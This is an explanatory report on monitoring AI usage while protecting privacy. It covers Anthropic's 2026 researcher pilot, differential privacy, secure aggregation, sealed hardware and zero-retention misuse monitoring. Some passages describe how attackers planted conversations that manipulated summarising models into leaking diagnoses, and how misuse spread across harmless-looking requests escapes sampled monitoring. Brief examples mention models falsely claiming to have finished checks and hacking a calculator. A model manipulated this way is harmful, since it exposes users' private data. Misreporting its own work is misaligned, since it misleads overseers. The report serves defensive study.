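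Anthropic can screen conversations before clustering them, which raises the share of relevant cases. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use may disempower people, used automatic screening to cut about 1.5 million interactions to 110,000. However, any relevant conversations the screening model misses are left out of the clusters.

### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups choose the questions for studies of its usage data: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and the evaluation group METR. Anthropic (2026) believes these are the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

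Each group wrote its facets and tried them on WildChat, the public collection of older chats. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions, and Anthropic then ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude.ai chatbot, and METR studied Claude Code, a coding agent. The researchers received cluster descriptions and tallies but never saw the conversations themselves.

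All the conversations came from Free, Pro and Max plans, which are for individuals. Anthropic left out Team and Enterprise customers and everyone who uses Claude through its programming interface, so the pilot did not measure how Claude behaves inside other companies' products.

Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic still had considerable influence, because it picked groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the runs, and read every cluster description before passing it on.

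Anthropic redacted or removed 1.9% of the open-ended clusters for Stanford, 3.3% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR. These clusters held 3% to 4.3% of each study's conversations. The Oxford figures leave out one facet, which Anthropic withdrew because it suspected bad wording had produced misleading descriptions.

Anthropic shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users had got around its safeguards, which makes sense for data that anyone can download. But another company's safety team would probably find the withheld descriptions the most useful, so companies that wanted to help one another would need a confidential channel as well as public releases.

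The Stanford group has published its full results in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reports that 49.7% of conversations contained friction, defined as anything that slowed the user's progress. Hallucination was the source in 8.3% of those, or about 4% of the whole sample. Oxford's early results link Claude's warmth to more positive users, and METR's suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

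A percentage can change meaning between documents when one leaves out what it is a percentage of. Anthropic's announcement says that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Shao and colleagues give 56%, but only of conversations that had a clear task, which excludes 34% of the total. As a share of all conversations, the figure is about 37%.

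Anthropic concluded that the pilot was slow by an AI lab's standards and "resource intensive", and it has not decided whether to scale it up. The pilot probably used mostly staff time, because the tool is cheap enough for Anthropic to run routinely. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the company's new privacy-preserving telemetry samples some conversations every day. Reviewing every question and description by hand each day would be much harder, especially for several companies.

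### How cluster summaries go wrong

If a facet requires Claude to say what went wrong in each conversation and does not allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find something wrong in every one. In Anthropic's example, a facet covers users' attitudes to running, and Claude might infer that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity. If one conversation in 1,000 in a safety dataset contains a real problem, such a facet would produce 999 spurious problems for every real one. Anthropic advises researchers to offer a "nothing notable" option or to cluster only conversations that a separate classifier has flagged.

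Claude also tends to make minor faults sound serious. It may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", or a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". Anthropic encourages this by prompting Claude to name harmful behaviour clearly and to slightly prefer cluster names that do so. Marta's cluster could be named "Deceived users about financial records" even if most of its conversations involved an honest mistake. An analyst looking for harm can accept a few exaggerated descriptions, but they become a problem when someone quotes the size of the cluster as the rate of deception.

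Cluster sizes are unreliable for other reasons too. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster may double in size from one month to the next just because the data was divided differently. Anthropic merges some groups that are too small to publish, so one cluster can combine unrelated behaviour. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

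For these reasons, Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains. Fixed categories solve the problem of shifting clusters, but Claude still assigns the labels, and its answers can change when a question is worded slightly differently.

These effects can be large. For each facet, the Stanford researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The two agreed only 56% of the time. The researchers rewrote the questions until agreement reached 100%, but they used the same ten conversations throughout, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well Claude would label new ones. Even if Claude labelled ten out of ten fresh conversations correctly, its true accuracy could still be 74%. The answer format also mattered. On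 three scales from 1 to 5, Claude tended to choose 3, so the researchers changed them to run from 1 to 6, which has no midpoint.

WildChat was also an imperfect test, because it contains more casual and creative use than Claude's real traffic. Some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations. Anthropic's researchers refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups could not, since each new round of results would have needed another privacy review. They also could not read the conversations to find out which labels were wrong.

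Anthropic could do part of this checking for outside researchers. In 2024 Tamkin and colleagues compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries by hand. A few authorised employees could label several hundred conversations for each important question, and Anthropic could then give researchers the judge's error rates without showing them any text. Employees would read some users' conversations, which would reduce those users' privacy a little but make the numbers much more trustworthy.

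### Attempts to recover private details

Before releasing the pilot's data, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to attack it. The researchers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available. They also had Anthropic's privacy threat model, which describes what an attacker might want, know and be able to do. It lists four harms: linking a person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about someone, exposing a small group, and revealing an organisation's private activities. It assumes a competent attacker who knows how Anthropic Insights works and can use the web and the best AI models.

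The Imperial researchers re-identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description contained phrases distinctive of that project. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm, since many unrelated people use the software. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to change how Claude writes the descriptions.

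This is good evidence about an attacker who reads the published data. The Imperial researchers received finished clusters, so they did not test an attacker who adds conversations before Anthropic analyses them.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested that second kind of attack on a local copy of Clio. They mixed synthetic medical conversations with 1,000 from WildChat. Their attacker knew a fictional patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the diagnosis. The attacker planted conversations that were likely to join the patient's cluster and that manipulated the models into revealing the diagnosis in the cluster's description.

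The researchers tried several families of models. The results differed greatly between Qwen, a family of open-weight models, and Claude:

| | Qwen | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Patients for whom a cluster description gave the attacker a diagnosis | 65% | 17% |
| Correct diagnoses when the attacker also had to guess the remaining cases | 71% | 34% |
| Correct diagnoses from guessing alone | 22% | 22% |

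The diagnoses in the first row were almost always right. The often-quoted figure of 65% is for Qwen, although Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude. With Claude, the attack worked on about one patient in six. It also worked less often on larger samples. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of Claude cases that leaked fell from 26% with 1,000 conversations to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. The pilot's samples each had more than 100,000 conversations.

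The results for Clio's privacy check are more worrying. Across all the models, 163 cluster descriptions revealed a diagnosis, and the check flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy rating, on the grounds that they contained no names and that ages and symptoms are common information. The check may well be good at spotting names, as the 2024 test suggested, but someone who already knows a patient's age and symptoms can learn the diagnosis from a description that doesn't name the patient.

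Anthropic accepts that planting conversations is possible but considers it impractical. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic, then pass automatic and human review. Outside researchers can't run queries themselves, and Anthropic tries their questions on WildChat first.

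Annamalai and colleagues reply that a dishonest researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's design in advance. They argue that users' privacy now depends on nobody inserting what might be millions of conversations. They cite Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors routinely operate on that scale. They also built a disguised version of the attack, whose descriptions look harmless to a human reviewer.

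Anthropic has the better argument for a one-off study like the pilot. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, it has a 99.9% chance of leaving out the patient's conversation, and the attacker cannot change that by planting more. A safety monitoring system would be easier to attack. It would have to cover far more of the traffic to catch rare failures, and ask the same questions on a regular schedule to spot changes. An attacker would then know the questions and the dates, and the target's conversation would probably be in the data. Anthropic says it would revisit part of its threat model if it supported research that follows use over time. Annamalai and colleagues found that a version with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the output, resisted the attack much better, though such systems produce less useful summaries.

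Private details can also leak without an attacker. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted unique strings, called canaries, in 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics. Many of the canaries were fake email addresses and phone numbers. A simple program then clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Canaries appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

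When Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and automatically deleted anything that looked like an identifier, the measured leaks fell to zero. This result is weaker than it looks, because the deletion program had patterns for the canaries themselves and would not have caught a paraphrase such as "a baker in Uppsala with 60 invoices". Clio uses Claude to summarise conversations rather than quote them, so the 96% leak rate does not apply to it. The experiment is mainly a warning to companies that might build a cheaper tool and illustrate each cluster with real examples.

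CanaryBench also gives a rough idea of how much a minimum cluster size leaves out. The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32, but those 32 still contained 93% of the canaries. The minimum therefore probably removed few conversations but a large share of the distinct topics. A company can accept this loss if it wants to know the most common uses of its model, but not if it is looking for unusual failures.

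### Why companies cannot add their summaries together

If several companies published cluster summaries, they could use one another's as leads. A safety team at OpenAI that read the description of Marta's cluster could search its own logs for cases where its models also claimed to have finished incomplete checks. The two companies wouldn't need the same tools or definitions.

Adding up the numbers is much harder, because companies ask different questions. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use assigned conversations to fixed labels and published only results that covered at least 100 users. Microsoft's study of health conversations used free-text summaries and clusters, much as Clio does. The rules can also vary within one company. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), a separate study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, reported only figures that covered more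 than 200 users.

Companies may also sample differently. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes drew conversations at random and sometimes drew individual replies, which makes long conversations more likely to appear. If failures are more common in long conversations, sampling replies will give a higher failure rate for the same model. Companies also use different models as judges, so another company's judge might not produce Stanford's 4% for hallucination even on the same conversations.

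Companies could avoid many of these problems by agreeing on a short list of fixed-category questions. They would all use the same wording, include a "none of these" option, sample in the same way, and publish the number of conversations behind every percentage. They could all test their judges on WildChat. The pilot has shown that a company can run an outsider's questions on its own data without handing over any conversations, so the next step could be to put the same questions to several companies.

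The minimum cluster size would still be a problem. If five companies each find the same new failure in 20 conversations, but each publishes only groups of 50 or more, all five will leave it out and nobody will learn that there were 100 cases. Anthropic's plan to raise its minimums would make this more common. A pool could find the failure only if the companies combined their counts before applying the minimum, which would require each company to share counts it currently considers too small to publish safely.

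## Adding privacy guarantees that can be proved or inspected

Differential privacy adds a measured amount of random noise, which could let companies safely publish the small counts they now withhold. Secure aggregation and trusted execution environments let several parties combine data that none of them can read. Clio's protections, by contrast, depend on a language model reliably leaving out private details.

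### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose a company runs the same analysis twice, once on all its conversations and once on all of them except Marta's. If the results would look almost the same either way, they can't reveal much about Marta. Differential privacy puts a number on "almost the same". An analysis M satisfies it, with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

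P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Adding or removing Marta's record can therefore change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ, such as one in a million. With an ε of 1, the factor is about 2.7, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Marta's conversation was in the data could be at most about 73% sure after seeing the results. With an ε of 5, they could be up to 99.3% sure. The limit holds whatever else they know about her, and whatever anyone later does with the published results.

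The protection from differential privacy depends on what counts as one record. If each conversation is a record with an ε of 1, and a user has 30 conversations about her health, the ε for all of them together is 30, which is almost no protection. Companies can avoid this by treating everything from one user as a single record, but then they have to limit how much each user can add to a count.

Repeated analyses also weaken the guarantee. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, explain that two analyses of the same data, each with privacy parameter ε, give a total of 2ε. Researchers therefore treat ε as a budget. If a company publishes a daily count with an ε of 1, the total ε for someone who uses its model every day reaches 30 after a month. To keep the monthly total at 1, the company would need 30 times as much noise in each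 count. But if each user can appear in only one category of failure, a table counting 19 categories uses no more of the budget than a single count.

### Where to add the noise

Suppose 100 of a model's 1 million users encounter a certain failure. The company wants to count them with an ε of 1.

In randomised response, each user's device adds noise before it sends anything. It sends the true answer with a probability of about 73% and the opposite answer otherwise. Nobody can be sure that a "yes" is true, so users need not trust the company. But the company receives about 269,000 false yeses and 73 true ones. If p is the probability of a true answer and N is the number of users, it can correct for the false answers:

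estimated failures = (yes answers − (1 − p) × N) / (2p − 1)

The number of yeses typically varies by chance by about 443. Dividing that by 2p − 1, which is 0.46, gives an error of about 960 in the estimated number of failures. The 100 failures can't be detected, because the estimate could easily be −800 or 1,000.

A strict enough privacy setting can hide common events too. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) gives an example in which 1% of a million phones have a sensitive app, and each phone sends a false answer 49% of the time. The company collecting the answers would wrongly conclude about a third of the time that no phone has the app.

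Now suppose a trusted collector receives the true answers, counts 100, and adds noise once to the total. The noise is usually a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and rarely produces large values. The typical error is √2/ε, or about 1.4, and the published count is within 3 of the truth 95% of the time.

| | Noise in every answer | Noise in the total |
|---|---|---|
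| Typical error with 1 million users | 960 | 1.4 |
| Typical error with 100 million users | 9,600 | 1.4 |
| Affected users needed to stand out among 1 million | About 1,900 | About 3 |

An error of 1.4 is negligible next to the judge's mistakes. If each user has one conversation, a judge with 99.9% specificity wrongly flags about 1,000 of the million conversations. Protecting privacy by adding noise to the total hardly affects the accuracy of the count, so companies would do better to improve the judge.

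### Adding numbers that nobody can read

The trusted collector in this example sees every user's true answer. Secure aggregation produces the same total without a trusted collector. Each user's device splits its answer into random-looking shares and sends them to servers run by different organisations. In the following example, three users answer 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and all sums keep only their last three digits.

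| | True answer | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 642 | 359 |
| Ben | 0 | 205 | 795 |
| Clara | 1 | 918 | 083 |
| Total | 2 | 765 | 237 |

Anna's shares add up to 1,001, which becomes 1 after subtracting 1,000. Server A receives only 642, which would be just as likely if her answer were 0. The servers add up their shares and publish the totals, 765 and 237. These add up to 1,002, which becomes 2 in the same way, so two users answered yes.

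A dishonest user could distort the total by sending shares that add up to 500 instead of 1. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's system, Prio, prevents this by having each device attach a proof that its answer is in the allowed range. The servers can check the proof together without learning the answer. In their tests, Prio was 5.7 times slower at processing submissions than a system with no privacy, while an earlier kind of proof made the servers 267 times slower.

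Users still have to trust that the servers' operators don't collude, because anyone with both shares can reconstruct the answer. One honest operator is enough to keep answers private, but the total is reliable only if all of them follow the rules. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, also warns operators against storing unencrypted shares with the same cloud company, because that company could combine them.

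Publishing a total can reveal a user's answer even if secure aggregation was used to compute it. An attacker who controls 999 of 1,000 devices can subtract those devices' answers from the total to learn the last device's answer. The draft therefore sets a minimum number of answers and suggests that each server add its own noise, so that users are protected even if one operator is dishonest. In the example with 100 failures, noise from two servers would raise the typical error from 1.4 to 2.

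The method already works on a large scale. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) explains that the company wanted to detect when a website suddenly became slower in Firefox, without collecting sensitive data about individuals. Firefox now uses Divvi Up, a service in which the nonprofit ISRG runs one of the two servers. In *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*, Jones and Geoghegan (2026) report that the service has processed more than 4.5 billion reports in over three years, with peaks above 450 million a week. They say the hardest barrier to such systems is finding an independent organisation to run the second server.

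However, these servers can only compute simple statistics, such as sums and histograms. They can't detect whether the model failed in a conversation, so each conversation has to be labeled first. A phone could do the labeling only with a small model.

### A judge model inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that hides data from the machine's operator and can prove which program it is running. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) proposed using these environments for private statistics because secure aggregation is hard to scale and vulnerable to fake users. Google first used the approach in Gboard, its phone keyboard. In 2025 the company added a language model and called the result provably private insights.

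Google's first example is Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Pixel phones. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe how Google learns what people record without reading the transcripts:

1. If the user has turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone", the phone may encrypt a transcript and upload it with a list of the programs that can process it.
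2. A key service, which also runs in sealed hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs.
3. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, reads the transcript inside the sealed hardware and assigns it a topic.
4. A program counts the topics, adds noise with an ε of 1, and releases only the noisy totals.

The code is public, and phones upload data only if the key service's software and the processing rules appear in a public log. The key service also tracks how often analysts have used each upload. According to Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Google can't wipe this record without destroying the keys to the data.

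Google's two accounts of the system differ on what its privacy guarantee covers. Lagzdin and Ramage call the guarantee "user-level", while Cheu and colleagues say it covers one upload from one device. The two descriptions are equivalent only if each user uploads once in the period. Cheu and colleagues tell customers who want to protect a user for a week to schedule uploads carefully, and they plan to have the system group a user's uploads automatically.

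The Recorder example counts topics, so it doesn't show how well the system would measure failures. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that a judge model in the sealed hardware could also rate Recorder's summaries, which would be much closer to safety monitoring. But the public rules fix the privacy settings, not the judge's question, which Google can change freely because the noise protects users whatever the judge is asked. Outsiders could verify that a published failure rate protects users' privacy, but not that it measures what the company says it does. A safety version should include the judge and its exact prompt in the public rules.

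The system also caps how much each upload can add to a count. If the analyst doesn't choose a cap, the system picks one near the 83rd percentile. Capping is sensible for topics, but it could hide a failure that happens hundreds of times to a few heavy users.

Users have to trust that the chip maker, such as AMD or Intel, does not collude with Google, and that reviewers of the public code have not missed a flaw. The hardware can also leak information through side channels, indirect clues such as the length or timing of encrypted messages. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, found two ways for a Google insider to exploit them. In one, the insider fills a batch with fake users and one real user. In an early version of the software, an encrypted message was 190 bytes long if the real user belonged to the same group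 as one of the fake users, and 217 bytes if not. Google now adds random padding to hide the difference. The paper also proposes a defence against the other attack, but lists four more side channels as open research problems. "Provably private" therefore describes the mathematics fairly but overstates the protection the hardware provides.

Sealed hardware also makes it harder to correct a judge's false alarms, because the best remedy is for people to read the flagged conversations, and nobody can. A company could measure the judge's error rates on conversations from volunteers, but the rates might differ on real traffic. Staff also couldn't read a conversation to find out how a serious failure happened. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, an OpenAI talk by Tetali on similar technology, lists incidents, users' appeals and software updates among the challenges. For logs that a provider can already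 read, the harm to investigations would probably outweigh the gain in privacy. Sealed hardware makes more sense for data the provider would otherwise not see at all.

### Private cluster summaries

Google has also built a system, *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), that adds differential privacy to cluster summaries. Much like Clio, it starts by turning each conversation into an embedding. It then places the cluster centres with some noise, so that no single conversation can move them much. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips the cluster if the result is too small. For the remaining clusters, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise, and passes only the most common ones to another language model, which writes the description.

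The model that writes the description never sees a conversation, so it can't repeat a private detail from one, even if an attacker has planted instructions in the conversation. The guarantee covers a single conversation, and Liu and colleagues leave protecting users with several conversations to future work.

The Urania paper tested its method on a public set of chatbot conversations and measured how many topics the method preserved from a simplified, non-private version of Clio. Each ε value below is the total for all steps, including choosing the keywords.

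| Total ε | Topics preserved |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to about 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues call the strictest setting "high privacy", but its ε is five times the one Google used for Recorder. They attribute much of the loss to the noisy clustering, which produces fewer centres and puts some where there are no conversations. A better algorithm might preserve more topics.

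When language models compared the two kinds of summary, they preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model rated them separately. A clear description of a common topic also does not help someone looking for a rare failure.

Knop and Liu report a privacy test in which an attacker tried to tell whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where guessing would score 0.5. Because it barely worked against either system, the test provides little evidence of how much safer Urania is. The stronger attack by Annamalai and colleagues was far less reliable against Urania at an ε of 25 than against Clio, but it regained much of its reliability at an ε of 50.

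### Why private systems miss new failures

Urania loses rare topics partly because of its design, but no differentially private system can reliably discover a failure that only a few people have met. Suppose a system makes up its categories from the data, and a certain category would never appear without the users who met a new failure. With none of those users in the data, the chance of publishing the category is zero. By the definition of differential privacy, adding one of them can raise the chance to at most δ. Adding another can raise it to at most e^ε × δ + δ, and so on. With k affected users,

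chance of publishing the category ≤ δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

If ε is 1, δ is one in a million and ten users encountered the failure, the chance of publishing its category is at most 1.3%. Even the best possible algorithm would need at least 14 affected users to reach a 50% chance.

If the failure is already on a list of categories, the system can publish that category's count every time, even when it is zero, so the category's appearance on the list reveals nothing about anyone. If ten users were affected, the published count, with noise added, would usually be between 7 and 13. A known failure can therefore be counted even in data where it would be nearly impossible to discover.

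Real systems need more than 14 cases. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, Google's newest system for private summaries, publish a newly discovered category only if its noisy count exceeds

threshold = 1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

Here σ is the typical size of the noise, and the noise exceeds Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) times σ with probability δ. If δ is one in a million, Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is about 4.75, so a σ of 5 gives a threshold of about 25. But SHIP has to divide its privacy budget among the attributes it studies and the levels of detail within them. With five attributes and three levels each, the noise is almost four times larger and the threshold is just over 100.

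Pooling cases before applying the threshold would not always be enough. If five companies had 20 cases each, their combined 100 would almost certainly pass a threshold of 25, but would usually fall short of a threshold just over 100.

SHIP partly avoids the problem by asking a language model to guess, from general knowledge, which categories the discovery step missed. In tests, it answered factual questions about the WildChat dataset an average of 12.7 percentage points more accurately than the best earlier private method. Guessing works for familiar subjects, such as common medical symptoms, but the model would probably not have guessed a fault as odd as GPT-5.1's calculator hacking.

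Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, describe a related problem with models that adapt to private data on users' devices. A model can become less safe or less accurate for a small group of users while the average over all devices looks normal, and privacy rules prevent the developer from examining that group. They base this on an analysis of existing benchmarks and did not measure how often it happens.

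Companies could separate finding new failures from counting them. Authorised staff at one company, who can read the relevant conversations in its logs, would find a new failure and write a general definition of it. Other companies could then add the definition to their lists and count cases privately. Differential privacy would not cover the definition, so someone would have to check that it doesn't identify anyone. But a single definition such as "the model said it had finished a check that it had skipped" is much easier to review than thousands of cluster summaries.

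### A private count across five companies

Companies could build a private count of AI failures from parts that already exist. Five companies that wanted to know how often their models falsely claim to have finished a check could proceed as follows:

1. They agree on a definition, a judge model and a one-week period, and count each user at most once.
2. Each company runs the judge on its own conversations, has staff review the flags, and counts the affected users and all users.
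3. It splits both numbers into random shares and sends one share of each number to each of two independent operators.
4. The operators add up the shares, add noise, and publish the totals if enough companies took part.
5. The companies record how much of the privacy budget they have used.

If five companies each have 1 million users, and 20 users at each company encountered the failure, the published total would be about 100 in 5 million, or one in 50,000. With an ε of 1 and noise from both operators, the typical error in the count would be 2, and no conversation would leave the company that holds it.

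The privacy budget would be a problem for continuous monitoring. Each user affects both totals, so a week's count would have an ε of 2, and a year of weekly counts would add up to an ε of 104 for a regular user. The companies could instead use an ε of 0.1 for each total, which would reduce the yearly ε to about 10. The typical error in the number of affected users would rise to 20, but the companies could still notice if the 100 cases became 200. They could also count monthly, or promise to protect each user's data for one week at a time rather than for the whole year.

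The operators would mainly protect the companies rather than the users. Each company already holds its users' conversations, so it could add noise to its own count and publish the result. The sum of the five noisy counts would typically be off by about 3, and users would have the same formal protection. Secure aggregation is useful only if the companies want to hide their individual counts from rivals. Even then, four companies could share their counts, subtract them from the total, and closely estimate the fifth's.

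The total would also hide a fault confined to one company. But if all 100 cases came from one company, that company would know its rate was five times the average and could investigate without telling anyone.

Sealed hardware could make the counts more comparable by proving that every company ran the same judge with the same prompt. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a small precedent in which Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined ran a safety test in sealed hardware. The hardware was meant to hide Anthropic's model from the institute and the institute's questions from Anthropic. The test took less than two hours after setup. Both the model, GPT-2, and the biology questions were already public, so the trial showed that the procedure works but not that it can handle a leading model. The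 paper also mentions that OpenMined supports the statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy in joint private analyses of their data, which is closer to a count across companies.

These guarantees don't prevent a company from sending false numbers. Geoghegan and colleagues say their protocol can check whether a submitted value is valid, "not that it is true". A company with 20 cases could report zero, and secure aggregation would make the lie harder to catch because nobody would see that company's number. Sealed hardware could prove that the right judge had run, but the company could leave the worst conversations out of the data it gave the judge. Beers and Toner suggest that future systems could stop companies from deleting logs before an audit. For now, an independent party would have to compare a sample of each company's original logs with the numbers it reported.

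## Monitoring traffic that the provider does not keep

A provider can look for patterns across conversations only if they still exist. Under zero data retention, the provider deletes them as soon as it has processed them, and customers in finance, healthcare and law often require this. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a system that leaves records with the customer and uses software to search them for misuse.

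### What single-request checks miss

Zero data retention is narrower than its name suggests. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible business customers that its staff can't review their prompts and responses, and that it won't train on them without permission. Software still checks each request as it comes in. OpenAI also keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. Some services don't qualify. Even for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI may store data from its agents interface, batch jobs and uploaded files until someone deletes it.

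Monitoring each request separately can miss misuse that is spread across several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A security engineer might ask either question. Together they may indicate a planned attack, but a provider that has deleted the first conversation can't make the connection.

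Stolen logins cause a similar problem, because a thief's request may look harmless by itself and stand out only when compared with the real owner's normal activity. Agents can also go wrong over many steps, for example by continuing after the user has told them to stop.

Researchers often leave out business traffic even when the provider has the logs. Anthropic's 2026 pilot covered only plans for individuals, and Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts from their study of ChatGPT. Much of the published evidence on ordinary use therefore comes from people chatting or coding on personal accounts, and it may not apply to an agent with access to a bank's records.

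### The dispute of summer 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models in its most capable class, the "Mythos class". It required 30-day retention of everything customers sent to the models. The rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, including on other companies' clouds, as Forrester warned customers the next day in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

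Many businesses objected, especially in regulated industries. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and that the company could lose business if competitors didn't adopt it too, but called retention essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests.

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, and said it could find such attacks without letting its staff see any content. The post didn't name Anthropic, but the *Wall Street Journal* read it as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that Anthropic had been working on a similar system with more than 100 customers and that the two companies had reached "the same solution", The Stack reported.

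Anthropic formally announced the system on September 1 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention.

The CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates this retreat. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention is still the default. The temporary exception covers the Fable models (now including 5.2) but not Mythos. Eligible customers can use it only for their own internal business applications, although some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers.

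The exception seems inconsistent with the risk report. If retention is essential for detecting attacks that span several requests, Anthropic has been running some of its most capable models without that safeguard since September. Classifiers still check each request, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception from a customer that misuses it. Large, vetted firms are unlikely to attack anyone themselves, but Anthropic's examples of misuse include thieves using business customers' stolen credentials.

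### How the two systems work

Suppose a thief steals a bank employee's login and asks Houze's two questions four days apart. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's setup guide, describes how OpenAI stores the records. Together with OpenAI's announcement, it gives this sequence:

1. OpenAI's classifiers check each request separately.
2. If a classifier refers a request, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the bank's own cloud storage. The bank has to leave the record there for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where it is, but no copy.
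3. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests.
4. If they find one, the bank receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The bank can investigate in its own records and, if it wants to appeal, show OpenAI some of them.

The selection in the second step could be a serious weakness. Neither of the thief's questions looks dangerous, so the classifiers might not refer either one. If the sampling rule picked one conversation in ten at random, there would be a 1% chance that both were stored. If an attacker spread the work over 20 harmless-looking conversations, there would be a 61% chance that at least two were stored. OpenAI can reduce the problem by setting the classifiers to refer anything remotely relevant, or by sampling whole accounts. Its announcement doesn't give the sampling rate.

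Anthropic describes a broader search, in which automated systems examine a "rolling window of traffic" for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. The window would presumably contain both of the thief's questions, even if neither had raised suspicion. Any flag goes to the bank, whose own staff review it.

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
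|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | The customer's storage; another version uses OpenAI's | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses |
| Who holds the keys | The customer can add its own key, without which OpenAI can't decrypt the records | The customer, if it chooses |
| What runs automatically | Checks on single requests and on patterns across them | Checks on single requests and on a rolling window of traffic |
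| Who receives the alert | The customer in full; OpenAI in brief | The customer |
| What the provider learns | Category and severity | Not stated |
| Who reviews it | The customer | The customer, if it chooses fully automated monitoring by Anthropic |
| How a customer appeals | By choosing to share evidence with OpenAI | Not stated |

Storage, keys and fully automated review are separate options in Anthropic's system. A bank that moves its logs to its own cloud but doesn't choose fully automated review has not ruled out review by Anthropic's staff.

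The biggest difference is who can act on an alert. If someone steals an employee's login, the bank should get the alert, because it can lock the account and call the employee. But if the customer is a front for criminals, Anthropic's system would send the alert to the suspects. Anthropic hasn't said in its announcement whether it also receives a copy, or what happens when a customer ignores an alert.

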